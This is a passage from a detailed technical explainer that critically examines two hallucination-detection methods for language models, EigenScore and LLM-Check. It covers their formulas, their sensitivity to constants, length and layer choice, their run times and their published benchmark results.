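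Readers can test other values of the constant by subtracting 0.001 from each published eigenvalue and adding the new value. The iron and *Alchemyst* questions have nearly equal scores in the paper, although the iron answers have seven wordings and the *Alchemyst* answers have six.

| α | Iron | *Alchemyst* | More suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.07 | −1.01 | *Alchemyst* |
| 0.001 | −1.40 | −1.41 | Iron, barely |
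| 0.000001 | −2.30 | −2.61 | Iron |

A very small $\alpha$ makes the score close to a count of different wordings, because the repeats dominate the average. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to how far apart the answers are. Changing $\alpha$ can therefore change the AUROC, unlike changing the base of the logarithm, and the method does not determine the right balance.

The right size for $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling the magnitude of every vector would quadruple the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ but leave $\alpha$ unchanged. Dividing the dot products by the number of coordinates shrinks the eigenvalues instead. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the questions are then ranked as if $\alpha$ had risen from 0.001 to about 4.1. The published formula doesn't include this division, and neither does the version in LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty measures,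 according to its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*.

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a score that needs no such constant. They take the singular values of the matrix of answer vectors, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix of the vectors' dot products. They divide each singular value by the total, calculate the entropy of the resulting proportions and raise *e* to that power. The result, called the effective rank, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 10 for ten perpendicular vectors of equal length.

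Wang and colleagues describe this number as an effective count of semantic categories, but differences in wording can also raise it. The formula gives about 4.2 for the Latin Mass question when applied to Chen and colleagues' published eigenvalues, although the answers name only two years. It gives about 3.4 for the decency question, where the answers name three people.

In practice, removing $\alpha$ made little difference. Wang and colleagues compared EigenScore with effective rank on four datasets, using ROUGE-L labels. EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.762 for Llama-2-7B, 0.752 for Llama-2-13B and 0.771 for Mistral-7B, and effective rank's was at most 0.006 higher. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested a measure called effective rank, but on the assumption that higher values mean better-grounded answers. That measure did not consistently track hallucination when the labels were closer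 to human judgment.

### Does EigenScore measure entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify the score by saying that it represents differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. If vectors with $d$ coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), their differential entropy is

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log\det C + \text{constant}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together around their averages. The formula is standard, but EigenScore departs from it in several ways.

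A covariance matrix measures variation around the average answer, so EigenScore should subtract the average of the ten vectors from each of them. Instead, it subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates. With three coordinates, for example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) both become (−1, 0, 1), so they count as duplicates in the score. With thousands of coordinates, two answers would rarely differ only by the same amount in every coordinate. LM-Polygraph centres the vectors in the same way.

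The centring also doesn't remove what the answers have in common. Subtracting the average answer from ten identical ones would leave only zeros, so every eigenvalue would be 0.001 and the score would be −3.00. The published score is −2.63 because the part the vectors share produces one large eigenvalue. In the published cases, the largest eigenvalue adds between about 0.03 and 0.07 to the score. The centring therefore undermines the claim about entropy more than it affects the ranking.

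The entropy formula also uses a matrix with one row per coordinate, while EigenScore's matrix has one row per answer. This difference alone does not change how questions rank, because the logarithm of the larger determinant equals the logarithm of the smaller one plus $(d-K)\log\alpha$, which is the same for every question. This follows from an identity used in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator* (Zhouyin and Liu, 2021), the paper Chen and colleagues cite for the entropy formula.

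But the size of that extra term shows that ten answers give little information about entropy in so many dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates and ten answers, 4,086 eigenvalues of the large matrix equal $\alpha$, and their logarithms add up to −12,258. The eigenvalues that depend on the answers contribute only about −26 to −10 in the published cases, so an entropy estimate from this matrix would consist almost entirely of the term set by the arbitrary constant $\alpha$.

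Choosing a better constant would not solve this. Cai and colleagues proved that when there are more dimensions than samples, no method can consistently estimate the log-determinant of a Gaussian's covariance matrix, meaning with an error that shrinks toward zero as the data grow. This holds even if the coordinates are known to be uncorrelated and equally variable.

Repeated answers don't fit the Gaussian model either. Identical vectors occupy a single point, which has a differential entropy of minus infinity. Zhouyin and Liu avoid a similar problem by adding random noise to the vectors, which raises the diagonal of the covariance matrix much as $\alpha$ does. If $\alpha$ is read as added noise, the score for ten copies of "electors" mostly reflects that noise. EigenScore may still be useful for ranking questions, since a measure of spread doesn't have to be an entropy. But the Gaussian formula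 doesn't establish that it detects hallucinations, so that has to be tested.

### Feature clipping

EigenScore misses errors that the model repeats across samples, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B produces many extreme values and suspected that these make the model overconfident. They therefore limit these values during generation, a step called feature clipping, so that the model might give varied answers where it would otherwise have repeated one.

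The program stores the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens in a memory bank. For each coordinate, it sets cut-offs at the highest and lowest 0.2% of the stored values, or about six values at each end. When the model writes a new token, the program replaces any value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off. If the cut-offs for one coordinate are −2 and 3, for example, a value of 9 becomes 3 and a value of 1 stays the same. The memory bank changes as new tokens enter it, so the answers to a question can depend on which questions came before.

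The measured gains are small. These are the AUROC figures with labels from sentence similarity:

| Model and dataset | EigenScore without clipping | EigenScore with clipping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 79.3% | 80.4% | 1.1 points |
| LLaMA-7B, NQ | 75.9% | 76.5% | 0.6 points |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 75.3% | 76.5% | 1.2 points |
| OPT-6.7B, NQ | 77.1% | 77.9% | 0.8 points |

CoQA contains conversational questions about a given text, and NQ contains the Google queries. The paper's largest gain from clipping, 1.8 points, was for a different score, which averages the word overlap between pairs of sampled answers.

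The source of the cut-offs matters about as much as clipping itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, only cut-offs from the memory bank improved AUROC on both CoQA and NQ. Cut-offs set from the current input alone gave 78.1% on CoQA and 74.8% on NQ, both worse than without clipping. Cut-offs calculated in advance from a batch of inputs gave 79.9% and 75.3%, which is better than no clipping on CoQA but worse on NQ.

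The paper illustrates clipping with three questions on which the model had repeated an answer labeled wrong. One asked who sang on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky". Before clipping, all ten answers named Freddie Mercury. After clipping, one correctly named Clare Torry, but the score rose only from −2.63 to −2.38, so the detector still missed the error.

The other two cases count as successes, but their labels are doubtful. One question asked for the top five wine-producing states, and the model kept answering "California". With clipping, the model gave a mixture of states, and the score rose from −2.42 to −1.32. The paper gives "Washington" as the reference answer, but California produces more wine than any other state, so the original answer was incomplete rather than false.

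The other question asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4". The model repeatedly answered Edward Kenway, the game's main character, but the reference answer was "third-person perspective", which describes the camera view. With clipping, the model also gave names such as Connor and Alexander Hamilton, which raised the score from −2.67 to −1.68, just above the threshold. This counted as a detected error in the benchmark, although the model's original answer was correct.

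These three examples show that clipping can spread out right answers as well as wrong ones, but they are too few to tell us how often this happens. Clipping improves detection only if it spreads out the wrong answers more.

### Temperature, number of answers and layer

EigenScore measures how much sampled answers vary, so it depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives the one-token answers "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, ten sampled answers are all the same about 3% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to about 19%, and at 0.1 to more than 99%, so the score could hardly distinguish this question from one where a single answer had nearly all the probability to begin with. At very high temperatures, even well-known answers vary.

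Chen and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly above a temperature of 1 and recommend a value between 0.1 and 1. Wang and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B cast doubt on the lower end of that range. EigenScore's average AUROC in those tests was 0.768 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.771 at 1. At 0.1 and 2, the best of the five comparison methods, which included EigenScore, was one that has the model judge its own answer. That method averaged 0.703 at 0.1 and 0.664 at 2, so EigenScore scored no higher than that at either temperature.

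More samples generally help at first. In Chen and colleagues' test of LLaMA-7B on NQ, performance improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off. They suggest 20 as the best compromise between accuracy and cost, although their main experiments use ten. Wang and colleagues found a less regular pattern:

| Model | 10 answers | 15 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
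| Llama-2-13B | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.753 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.784 |

The number of answers also changes the scale of the score. With the vectors from the Stanley Cup case, five identical answers would score −2.32, ten would score −2.63 and twenty would score −2.80. A threshold chosen for one number of answers therefore should not be reused for another. Generating the answers takes most of the time, since clipping and calculating the score take only 0.06 seconds per question in Chen and colleagues' setup.

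Studies disagree on how much the choice of layer matters. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, Chen and colleagues found that layers near the middle worked significantly better than early or final ones, and that the last token worked better than an average over all tokens. *Generation Space Size* found no difference between layers in two other models, though its task was to compare prompts by how open-ended they are. For effective rank, Wang and colleagues found that the middle layer beat the last one by less than 0.006 on average in their main setup. The benefit of the middle layer may therefore depend on the model or task.

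Later studies use the name EigenScore for somewhat different calculations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) samples at a temperature of 0.7 and takes the last token's state from the final layer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also uses the final layer by default, but averages the states of all the tokens in each answer. Both choices performed worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) keeps the last token and a middle layer but leaves out feature clipping. LM-Polygraph's scoring code also omits clipping. It uses natural logarithms, so the threshold of −1.74 would become −4.01 even with all other settings unchanged.

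## LLM-Check: scoring one answer from hidden states and attention

Unlike EigenScore, which needs several answers to the same question, LLM-Check needs only the one the user received. Besides perplexity and the entropy scores described earlier, it includes a Hidden Score, computed from the tokens' hidden states, and an Attention Score, computed from the model's attention maps.

### One pass over the prompt and the answer

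LLM-Check joins the prompt and the answer into one text, in which the chat format's markers show where the answer begins. A model processes this text in a single pass by teacher forcing. Each transformer layer has a feedforward component as well as attention, but Sriramanan and colleagues do not score the feedforward component because it processes each token separately and so cannot show how tokens relate to each other.

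Each layer gives its own Hidden Score and Attention Score, so the user has to choose a layer. The procedure has no random steps, so scoring the same text again gives the same result.

EigenScore and the Hidden Score both take the logarithm of a determinant, but the matrices compare different things:

| | EigenScore | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the matrix compares | Several answers to one question | The tokens of one text | The tokens of one text |
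| Size of the matrix | 10 × 10 for ten answers | 500 × 500 for 500 tokens | 500 × 500 for each head |
| What a high score indicates | The answers differ from each other | The tokens' hidden states are long or point in different directions | The tokens put much of their attention on themselves |

When the original model is closed, LLM-Check runs the text through an open substitute. In one test, Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to score summaries written by Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B.

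Scoring an answer with a substitute model changes which errors the method could detect. The substitute must have learned something about the topic to process a false statement differently from a true one. Suppose GPT-4 correctly names the winner of a minor chess tournament that was not in Llama-2's training data. Llama-2 then has little basis for processing the right name differently from a wrong one. But a substitute could also expose an error that the original model makes with full confidence, as long as the substitute has not learned the same misconception.

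Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model's training data covered the topic reasonably well. They also note that using a substitute model makes it harder to choose a layer, because the layers of different models do not correspond in any simple way.

### The Hidden Score as a volume

Suppose the prompt and answer have $m$ tokens in total, and each hidden state has $d$ numbers. The hidden states at one layer form a matrix $H$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Multiplying $H^\top$ by $H$ gives an $m \times m$ table of the dot products between tokens. The Hidden Score is the logarithm of this table's determinant, divided by the number of tokens:

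$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$, and the factor of 2 appears because the table's eigenvalues are $\sigma_i^2$. Sriramanan and colleagues call the table a covariance matrix, although they do not subtract an average from the vectors. They found that centring it as EigenScore does made no noticeable difference.

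As with EigenScore, the square root of the determinant is a volume, here the volume of the shape whose edges are the tokens' hidden states. The score is therefore twice the logarithm of this volume, divided by the number of tokens. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) describe a larger volume as a sign of a more diffuse representation.

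The volume can also be built up one token at a time. The area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, and the volume of a box with slanted sides is the area of its base times its height. In the same way, each new token multiplies the volume by the height of its vector above the space that the earlier vectors span. If $h_j$ is that height for token $j$, and $h_1$ is the length of the first vector, then

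$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log h_j$$

For example, three tokens might have the hidden states (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1). The first vector has length 2. The second ends at a distance of 1 from the line through the first, and the third ends only 0.1 from the plane of the other two. The parallelepiped they span has volume 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, so with natural logarithms the score is (2/3) ln 0.2, or −1.07. If the third vector were (1, 1, 1), the volume would be 2 and the score 0.46. A token therefore lowers the score when its hidden state is nearly a linear combination of earlier ones.

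This calculation fails when a text has more tokens than each hidden state has numbers. In three dimensions, for example, three vectors can span the whole space, so a fourth would have a height of zero. The determinant would be zero and its logarithm undefined. In practice, rounding errors may leave tiny values in place of zeros, and the score would depend on those errors.

Llama-2-7B avoids the problem because its hidden states have 4,096 numbers and it accepts at most 4,096 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of the same size but accepts about 128,000 tokens. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, as EigenScore does, would keep the determinant above zero, but the score would then partly depend on the constant chosen. With a constant of 0.001, each token beyond the 4,096th would contribute an eigenvalue of about 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.91.

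The volume also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling every number in $H$ adds 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) to the Hidden Score, regardless of the text. A threshold chosen for one model or layer may therefore not suit another whose hidden states are larger.

### The Attention Score as a product of self-weights

The Attention Score applies the same logarithm and averaging to the attention maps, but the determinant is much easier to calculate. An attention map is lower triangular, meaning that everything above its diagonal is zero. Take the example map from earlier, with its zeros filled in:

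$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row has only one nonzero entry, so the determinant is 1.0 times the determinant of the 2 × 2 block at the lower right, which is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0 × 0.5 = 0.18. The weights below the diagonal do not affect the result, which is the product of the diagonal entries. The same steps work for a map of any size. As Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, the diagonal entries of a lower triangular matrix are its eigenvalues, so a program can read them off without a computationally intensive decomposition.

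For one head, the score is the average logarithm of the diagonal entries:

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A_{jj}$$

In the example, this is (ln 1.0 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.3)/3 = −0.57. In Yeats and colleagues' version, the Attention Score is the average of these values over all the heads in a layer. It cannot be above zero because no weight exceeds 1.

The score does not depend on where the rest of the attention goes. In the example, the third token puts a weight of 0.2 on the first token and 0.5 on the second. Swapping those two weights would leave the score unchanged, even if the first token came from a source document and the second was a comma. The Attention Score can show that a token draws little on its context, but not whether it draws on the relevant part.

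Averaging over heads may also hide useful differences. Binkowski and colleagues tested each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately on trivia questions. For 80% of the heads, the log-determinant differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Their test counted differences in either direction, so some heads may score higher on wrong answers and others lower. Averaging those heads would partly cancel the signal.

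Both the Hidden Score and the Attention Score include the prompt's tokens, while perplexity covers only the answer's. The prompt's hidden states and attention weights do not depend on the answer, which comes later, so they contribute the same amount to the sum for every answer to that prompt. If a prompt has 800 tokens and an answer has 200, raising the answer's average log self-attention by 0.4 raises the whole score by only 0.08. Differences between prompts could easily outweigh a change that small when a detector compares answers to different prompts.

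Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, tested this choice with Llama-3.1-8B on twelve datasets. They discarded the answers with the least favourable scores and measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers rose. On their scale, 0 means no better than discarding at random and 1 is the best possible result. The original Attention Score averaged 0.069. Leaving out the prompt's tokens raised this to 0.101, and also selecting one head per layer raised it to 0.144, which is still weak.

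### The "Ballad of Big Al" example

Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the Attention Score with two versions of a short article. The prompt contains five reference texts and asks for an article based only on them. The true version describes "The Ballad of Big Al", an episode of *Walking with Dinosaurs* about an *Allosaurus*. The false version, which comes from a dataset of deliberately inserted errors, changes the title, the dinosaur, the geological period and one of the broadcasters.

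Llama-2-7B processed both versions by teacher forcing. For three of the altered phrases, the paper gives the logarithm of each token's attention to itself at an intermediate layer, averaged over the heads:

| False phrase | Average | True phrase | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Song of Big Al | −5.42 | The Ballad of Big Al | −5.85 | 0.43 |
| The National Geographic Channel | −5.83 | The Discovery Channel | −6.60 | 0.77 |
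| Tyrannosaurus specimen called "Big Al" | −5.62 | Allosaurus specimen called "Big Al" | −5.91 | 0.29 |

(The individual values printed for the Discovery Channel and *Allosaurus* phrases average −6.65 and −5.89, which does not change the order. The dinosaur phrases also include a word or two of the next sentence.)

The false phrase has the higher average in every pair. The log values −5.42 and −5.85 correspond to typical self-weights of about 0.44% and 0.29%. Both versions of the article have the same number of tokens, so length does not affect the comparison. When Sriramanan and colleagues added up the values from the beginning of the text, the running total was consistently higher for the false version, although the difference did not grow at every token.

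The difference can come from the words after an error rather than from the false words themselves. The three tokens of the true name, "Allosaurus", average −5.41, which is slightly higher self-attention than the −5.57 average for the five tokens of the false name, "Tyrannosaurus". The false version has higher self-attention only in the words that follow. The eight tokens from "specimen" to the start of the next sentence are the same in both versions, but they average −5.65 after the false name and −6.18 after the true one. Sriramanan and colleagues cite these later tokens as evidence that the model is sensitive to the error.

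Copying could also explain the pattern. The true title appears in the references, so after "The Ballad", some heads may attend to the earlier "of Big Al" in the prompt. Since a token's attention weights add up to 1, attention to the references leaves less for the token itself. The false title has no exact match to copy from. This explanation would be consistent with the values for "of", which are −6.72 in the true title and −5.56 in the false one. If so, the score reflects whether the answer matches the source, and a false claim copied from an unreliable source would look like a true one. The example cannot show whether copying is the cause, because the true phrases are also the ones the references support.

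### Why higher scores should mean hallucination

LLM-Check flags an answer when its Hidden Score or Attention Score is above a threshold. Sriramanan and colleagues infer from examples such as Big Al, and from tests on labelled answers, that false answers tend to score higher. Neither formula implies this, and nor does the conjecture that a model's internal values differ between true and false text, since it doesn't specify which of the two will score higher.

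Either direction has a plausible explanation. High self-attention could mean that the preceding text offers little support for a token, which would make the token suspect. It could also mean that the model is building steadily on its own reasoning. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) interprets it this way, and Vazhentsev and colleagues likewise describe the Attention Score as a measure of confidence. A large volume could indicate confusion or just a text that covers many different things.

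Reading a score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. LLM-Check does not train a classifier, but users still need labelled answers to confirm whether a higher score indicates hallucination for their model and type of text.

### Dividing by length does not remove length

Sriramanan and colleagues divide both log-determinants by the number of tokens to remove their explicit dependence on length. This would be enough if a token's typical contribution stayed the same in longer texts, but for attention it changes in at least one simple case.

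Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly. The first token puts all its weight on itself, the second puts 1/2 on itself, the third 1/3, and token $j$ puts $1/j$. The product of these weights is $1/m!$, where $m!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $m$. The score is then

$$-\frac{1}{m}\ln(m!) \approx 1 - \ln m$$

The approximation, which comes from Stirling's formula, is close for texts of 100 tokens or more. The exact values are:

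| Tokens in prompt and answer | Score under uniform attention |
|---|---|
| 100 | −3.64 |
| 200 | −4.32 |
| 300 | −4.72 |
| 1,000 | −5.91 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 2.27, about three times the largest difference in the Big Al example. Going from 200 to 300 tokens lowers it by 0.40, nearly as much as the difference between the false and true titles. The differences in the example come from short phrases chosen because they contain errors, so the average difference over a whole text, where most words are the same in both versions, would probably be smaller.

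Dividing by $m$ corrects for the number of terms in the sum, but not for the way later tokens spread their attention over more tokens. Because LLM-Check interprets high scores as a sign of hallucination, this effect would make short texts look more hallucinated than long ones. Since $m$ includes the prompt, an answer would also look more hallucinated after a short question than after a long one.

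Real heads do not all spread their attention evenly. If every token after the first put half its attention weight on itself, the score would stay near −0.69 at any length. How much length affects the scores in a test therefore depends on how many heads spread their attention widely and how much the texts differ in length.

Sriramanan and colleagues compared the average Attention Score across types of text. It was −4.97 for a set of instructions, −4.94 for a set of assistant conversations and −5.12 for texts based on structured data. They take the similarity as a sign that the score is consistent across domains. But under uniform attention, texts about 20% longer would be enough to produce the gap of 0.18 between the highest and lowest averages. To judge whether that gap is small, we would also need to know how far the scores of true and false answers differ within each set.

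The Hidden Score may have a similar problem. Each token's height is the distance from its hidden state to the space spanned by all earlier hidden states. Adding earlier tokens can reduce that distance but never increase it. Later tokens therefore tend to contribute less, which would lower the average as the text grows, unless their hidden states also have larger norms.

### Run times and the claimed speed-ups

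Sriramanan and colleagues timed several detectors with Llama-2-7B on one Nvidia A5000 graphics card. The table shows each detector's average time per example, and the last column shows that time as a multiple of the Attention Score's time.

| Method | Seconds per example | Relative to the Attention Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Attention Score, all 32 layers | 0.22 | 1 |
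| Logit entropy | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Hidden Score, all 32 layers | 2.72 | 12 |
| FAVA model, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to mark errors | 9.71 | 44 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which checks an answer against other samples | 75.87 | 345 |
| INSIDE, which calculates EigenScore | 97.64 | 444 |

The paper claims speed-ups of "up to 45x and 450x" without stating which methods are being compared. The ratios in the table suggest that the Attention Score is 45 times faster than the FAVA model and 450 times faster than INSIDE. The Hidden Score is slower because it needs the singular values of a large matrix at every layer. It is about 36 times faster than INSIDE and 3.6 times faster than the FAVA model.

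INSIDE is slow because it has to generate extra answers, one token at a time. LLM-Check uses teacher forcing, which processes all the tokens of a finished text together. The difference in speed should therefore be larger for long passages, such as those in this timing test, than for answers of a few words.

These ratios also leave out the time the model takes to write the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues included it when they timed other detectors with Llama-3.1-8B on a faster card. Generating an answer took 1.16 seconds without a detector. With a detector that measures word overlap between samples, it took 6.11 seconds in total, about five times as long. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore takes about as long as that kind of detector. The slowest sampling method took 10.71 seconds in total. Avoiding sampling would therefore have cut a user's wait by a factor of about five to nine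 in that set-up, not 450.

When the answering model is open, a program could avoid the extra pass by recording the values needed for scoring while the model writes. The Attention Score would need very little storage because it uses only the diagonals of the attention maps. For a text of 1,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, the diagonals contain about a million weights, compared with about a billion in the full maps.

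## What the methods' own authors found

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on short answers to questions, while Sriramanan and colleagues tested LLM-Check mostly on longer passages and summaries. Both groups published their benchmark results in 2024, using models of that time. The labels also differed, so AUROCs from the two papers are not comparable.

### EigenScore on four sets of questions

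Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, three open models from Meta, without further training. Two of their four datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, come with a text that contains the answer. The model has to answer from memory in the other two, NQ (Google queries) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). Each dataset has between 3,610 and 9,960 questions.

Besides perplexity and length-normalized entropy, the comparison included lexical similarity, which is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA-7B, with labels from sentence similarity:

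| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalized entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.1% | 68.7% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| SQuAD | 57.5% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| NQ | 74.0% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| TriviaQA | 83.6% | 83.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% |

EigenScore leads perplexity by 16.3 percentage points on CoQA, but much of that lead probably comes from comparing ten answers instead of scoring one. Lexical similarity is a better baseline for testing whether hidden states add anything, because it also compares ten answers. EigenScore leads it by 5.6 points on CoQA and by 0.1 on TriviaQA. These results slightly favor EigenScore because only it used feature clipping. When both methods use clipping, the lead on CoQA is 3.8 points.

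On TriviaQA, perplexity beat EigenScore for all three models. Chen and colleagues say averaging over tokens works well there because most answers are only one or two words long. This fits the earlier example of the doubtful date in a long answer. But perplexity did worst on the two datasets that supply a text to read, and those also have the longer answers, so the results cannot separate the effect of answer length from that of having a text.

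The ranking was similar with exact-match labels. For LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached 83.0% on CoQA and perplexity reached 63.7%, while on TriviaQA EigenScore reached 82.4% and perplexity 82.5%. For OPT-6.7B, the two tied at 79.8% on NQ, and perplexity scored higher on TriviaQA, at 83.8% compared with 82.7%.

Stricter labels tended to help EigenScore more than perplexity. In the earlier CoQA example, raising the ROUGE-L threshold widened EigenScore's lead over perplexity from 11.2 to 15.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors perform better under a rigorous measure of correctness. The lead may also have grown because a strict label rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. Questions with many acceptable wordings would then produce more "wrong" labels and more varied samples, so EigenScore would match the labels without detecting any falsehood.

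Chance explains little of the larger gaps in AUROC. The standard error of an AUROC measures how much it typically varies from one random sample of answers to another. It is about one percentage point for a detector that does no better than guessing on 3,610 answers, half of them right. The differences on TriviaQA are so small that they are weak evidence of which score is better.

A separate comparison with semantic entropy is harder to interpret. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore scored 71.2% and semantic entropy 64.9%, but Chen and colleagues took the semantic entropy figure from another paper instead of running the method. They also followed that paper's settings, sampling five answers for LLaMA-7B instead of ten. Under these settings, EigenScore scored 9.2 points lower than in the main test. Using fewer answers cannot fully explain the drop, because EigenScore's result on OPT-6.7B also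 fell, from 76.5% to 71.9%, with ten answers in both tests.

### LLM-Check on annotated passages

The main test of LLM-Check uses a benchmark from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024). Mishra, Asai and colleagues collected responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 chat models to 200 requests for information, and 20 students marked the errors, with two students checking each response. Their agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the type of error. Hallucinations in the benchmark also include opinions, as well as claims that the students could neither confirm nor refute, so a passage labeled as hallucinated may contain nothing false.

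Sriramanan and colleagues took 167 passages with at least one marked error and 167 without any. Llama-2-7B read the passages by teacher forcing, including ones that other models had written. The last column of the table converts the published detection rates at 5% false positives into counts:

| Method | AUROC | Hallucinated passages caught, out of 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score, layer 21 | 72.34% | 25 |
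| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 59.03% | 22 |
| Hidden Score, layer 20 | 58.44% | 20 |
| Windowed entropy | 56.90% | 5 |
| Logit entropy | 53.80% | 5 |
| FAVA model | 53.29% | Not reported |
| Perplexity | 53.22% | 6 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 50.30% | Not reported |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 50.08% | Not reported |

Only the Attention Score does far better than chance, but at this threshold it still misses 142 of the 167 hallucinated passages and wrongly flags up to eight clean ones. Flagging 5% of all passages at random would catch about eight hallucinated passages, more than perplexity or either entropy score caught. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that detection at low false positive rates needs significant improvement.

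These counts are also unstable because the eight or nine clean passages with the highest scores set the threshold. The Attention Score caught 39 hallucinated passages at layer 19 and 25 at layer 21, although its AUROC was slightly lower at layer 19.

Sriramanan and colleagues trained a logistic regression to combine the scores but found no appreciable gain over the Attention Score alone. Classifiers they trained directly on hidden states reached an AUROC of at most 56.5%. They set aside about 100 of the 334 passages for testing, which left few examples for learning from hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers.

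### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Sriramanan and colleagues chose the layer for the Hidden Score and the Attention Score by calculating the AUROC for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B on the test passages and reporting the best. This favours the two scores over perplexity and entropy, which each have only one AUROC to report.

A calculation shows how large this advantage could be. For a useless detector, the standard error of the AUROC with $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ clean passages is

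$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 167 examples of each class, the standard error of a useless layer's AUROC is about 0.032. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. If all 32 layers were useless and independent, the best layer's AUROC would therefore average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.032, or about 0.565, and would exceed 0.593 about one time in twenty.

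The Hidden Score's 0.584 is within that range. The Attention Score's 0.723 is seven standard errors above chance, so picking the best layer cannot explain it. Results were similar when other models processed the passages: the Attention Score reached 0.717 with Vicuna-7B and 0.682 with Llama-3-8B, while the Hidden Score reached 0.582 and 0.571.

Each layer of a model builds on the output of the one before, so the layers are not independent. Sriramanan and colleagues found that the Hidden Score's performance was very stable across layers, which suggests that the 32 attempts largely repeated one another. If so, picking the best layer raises the result less than the calculation assumes, and the Hidden Score may carry a weak signal. The Attention Score's performance varied more, so its best result is more likely to overstate what a user would get from a layer chosen in advance.

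The usual remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Sriramanan and colleagues tried choosing it from 5, 20 or 50 pairs of passages and could already see the general pattern across layers. They recommend layers 19 to 23 of a 32-layer model for the Attention Score. But those pairs came from the same dataset as the test, so the experiment does not show that the chosen layer works for other kinds of text. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* chooses the layer and threshold on a validation set before testing. For trained probes, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) ranks the layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest.

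EigenScore avoids this problem by always using the middle layer, but that layer may be a poor choice for a given model. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer varied considerably between models and datasets, and that EigenScore's fixed layer performed much worse than the best one. On five sets of questions, EigenScore's average AUROC was 71.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model often kept writing after it had answered the question, which affects the hidden state of the last token. Cutting answers off after the first sentence improved every detector in the study.

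Binkowski and colleagues tested the Attention Score across all layers instead of picking the best one. Its AUROC was between 49% and 59% on six question sets and three newer models. Averaging in weak layers can hide a good one, but the lower results cannot be attributed to layer choice alone, because the answers, models and labels also differed.

### Problems with the comparison

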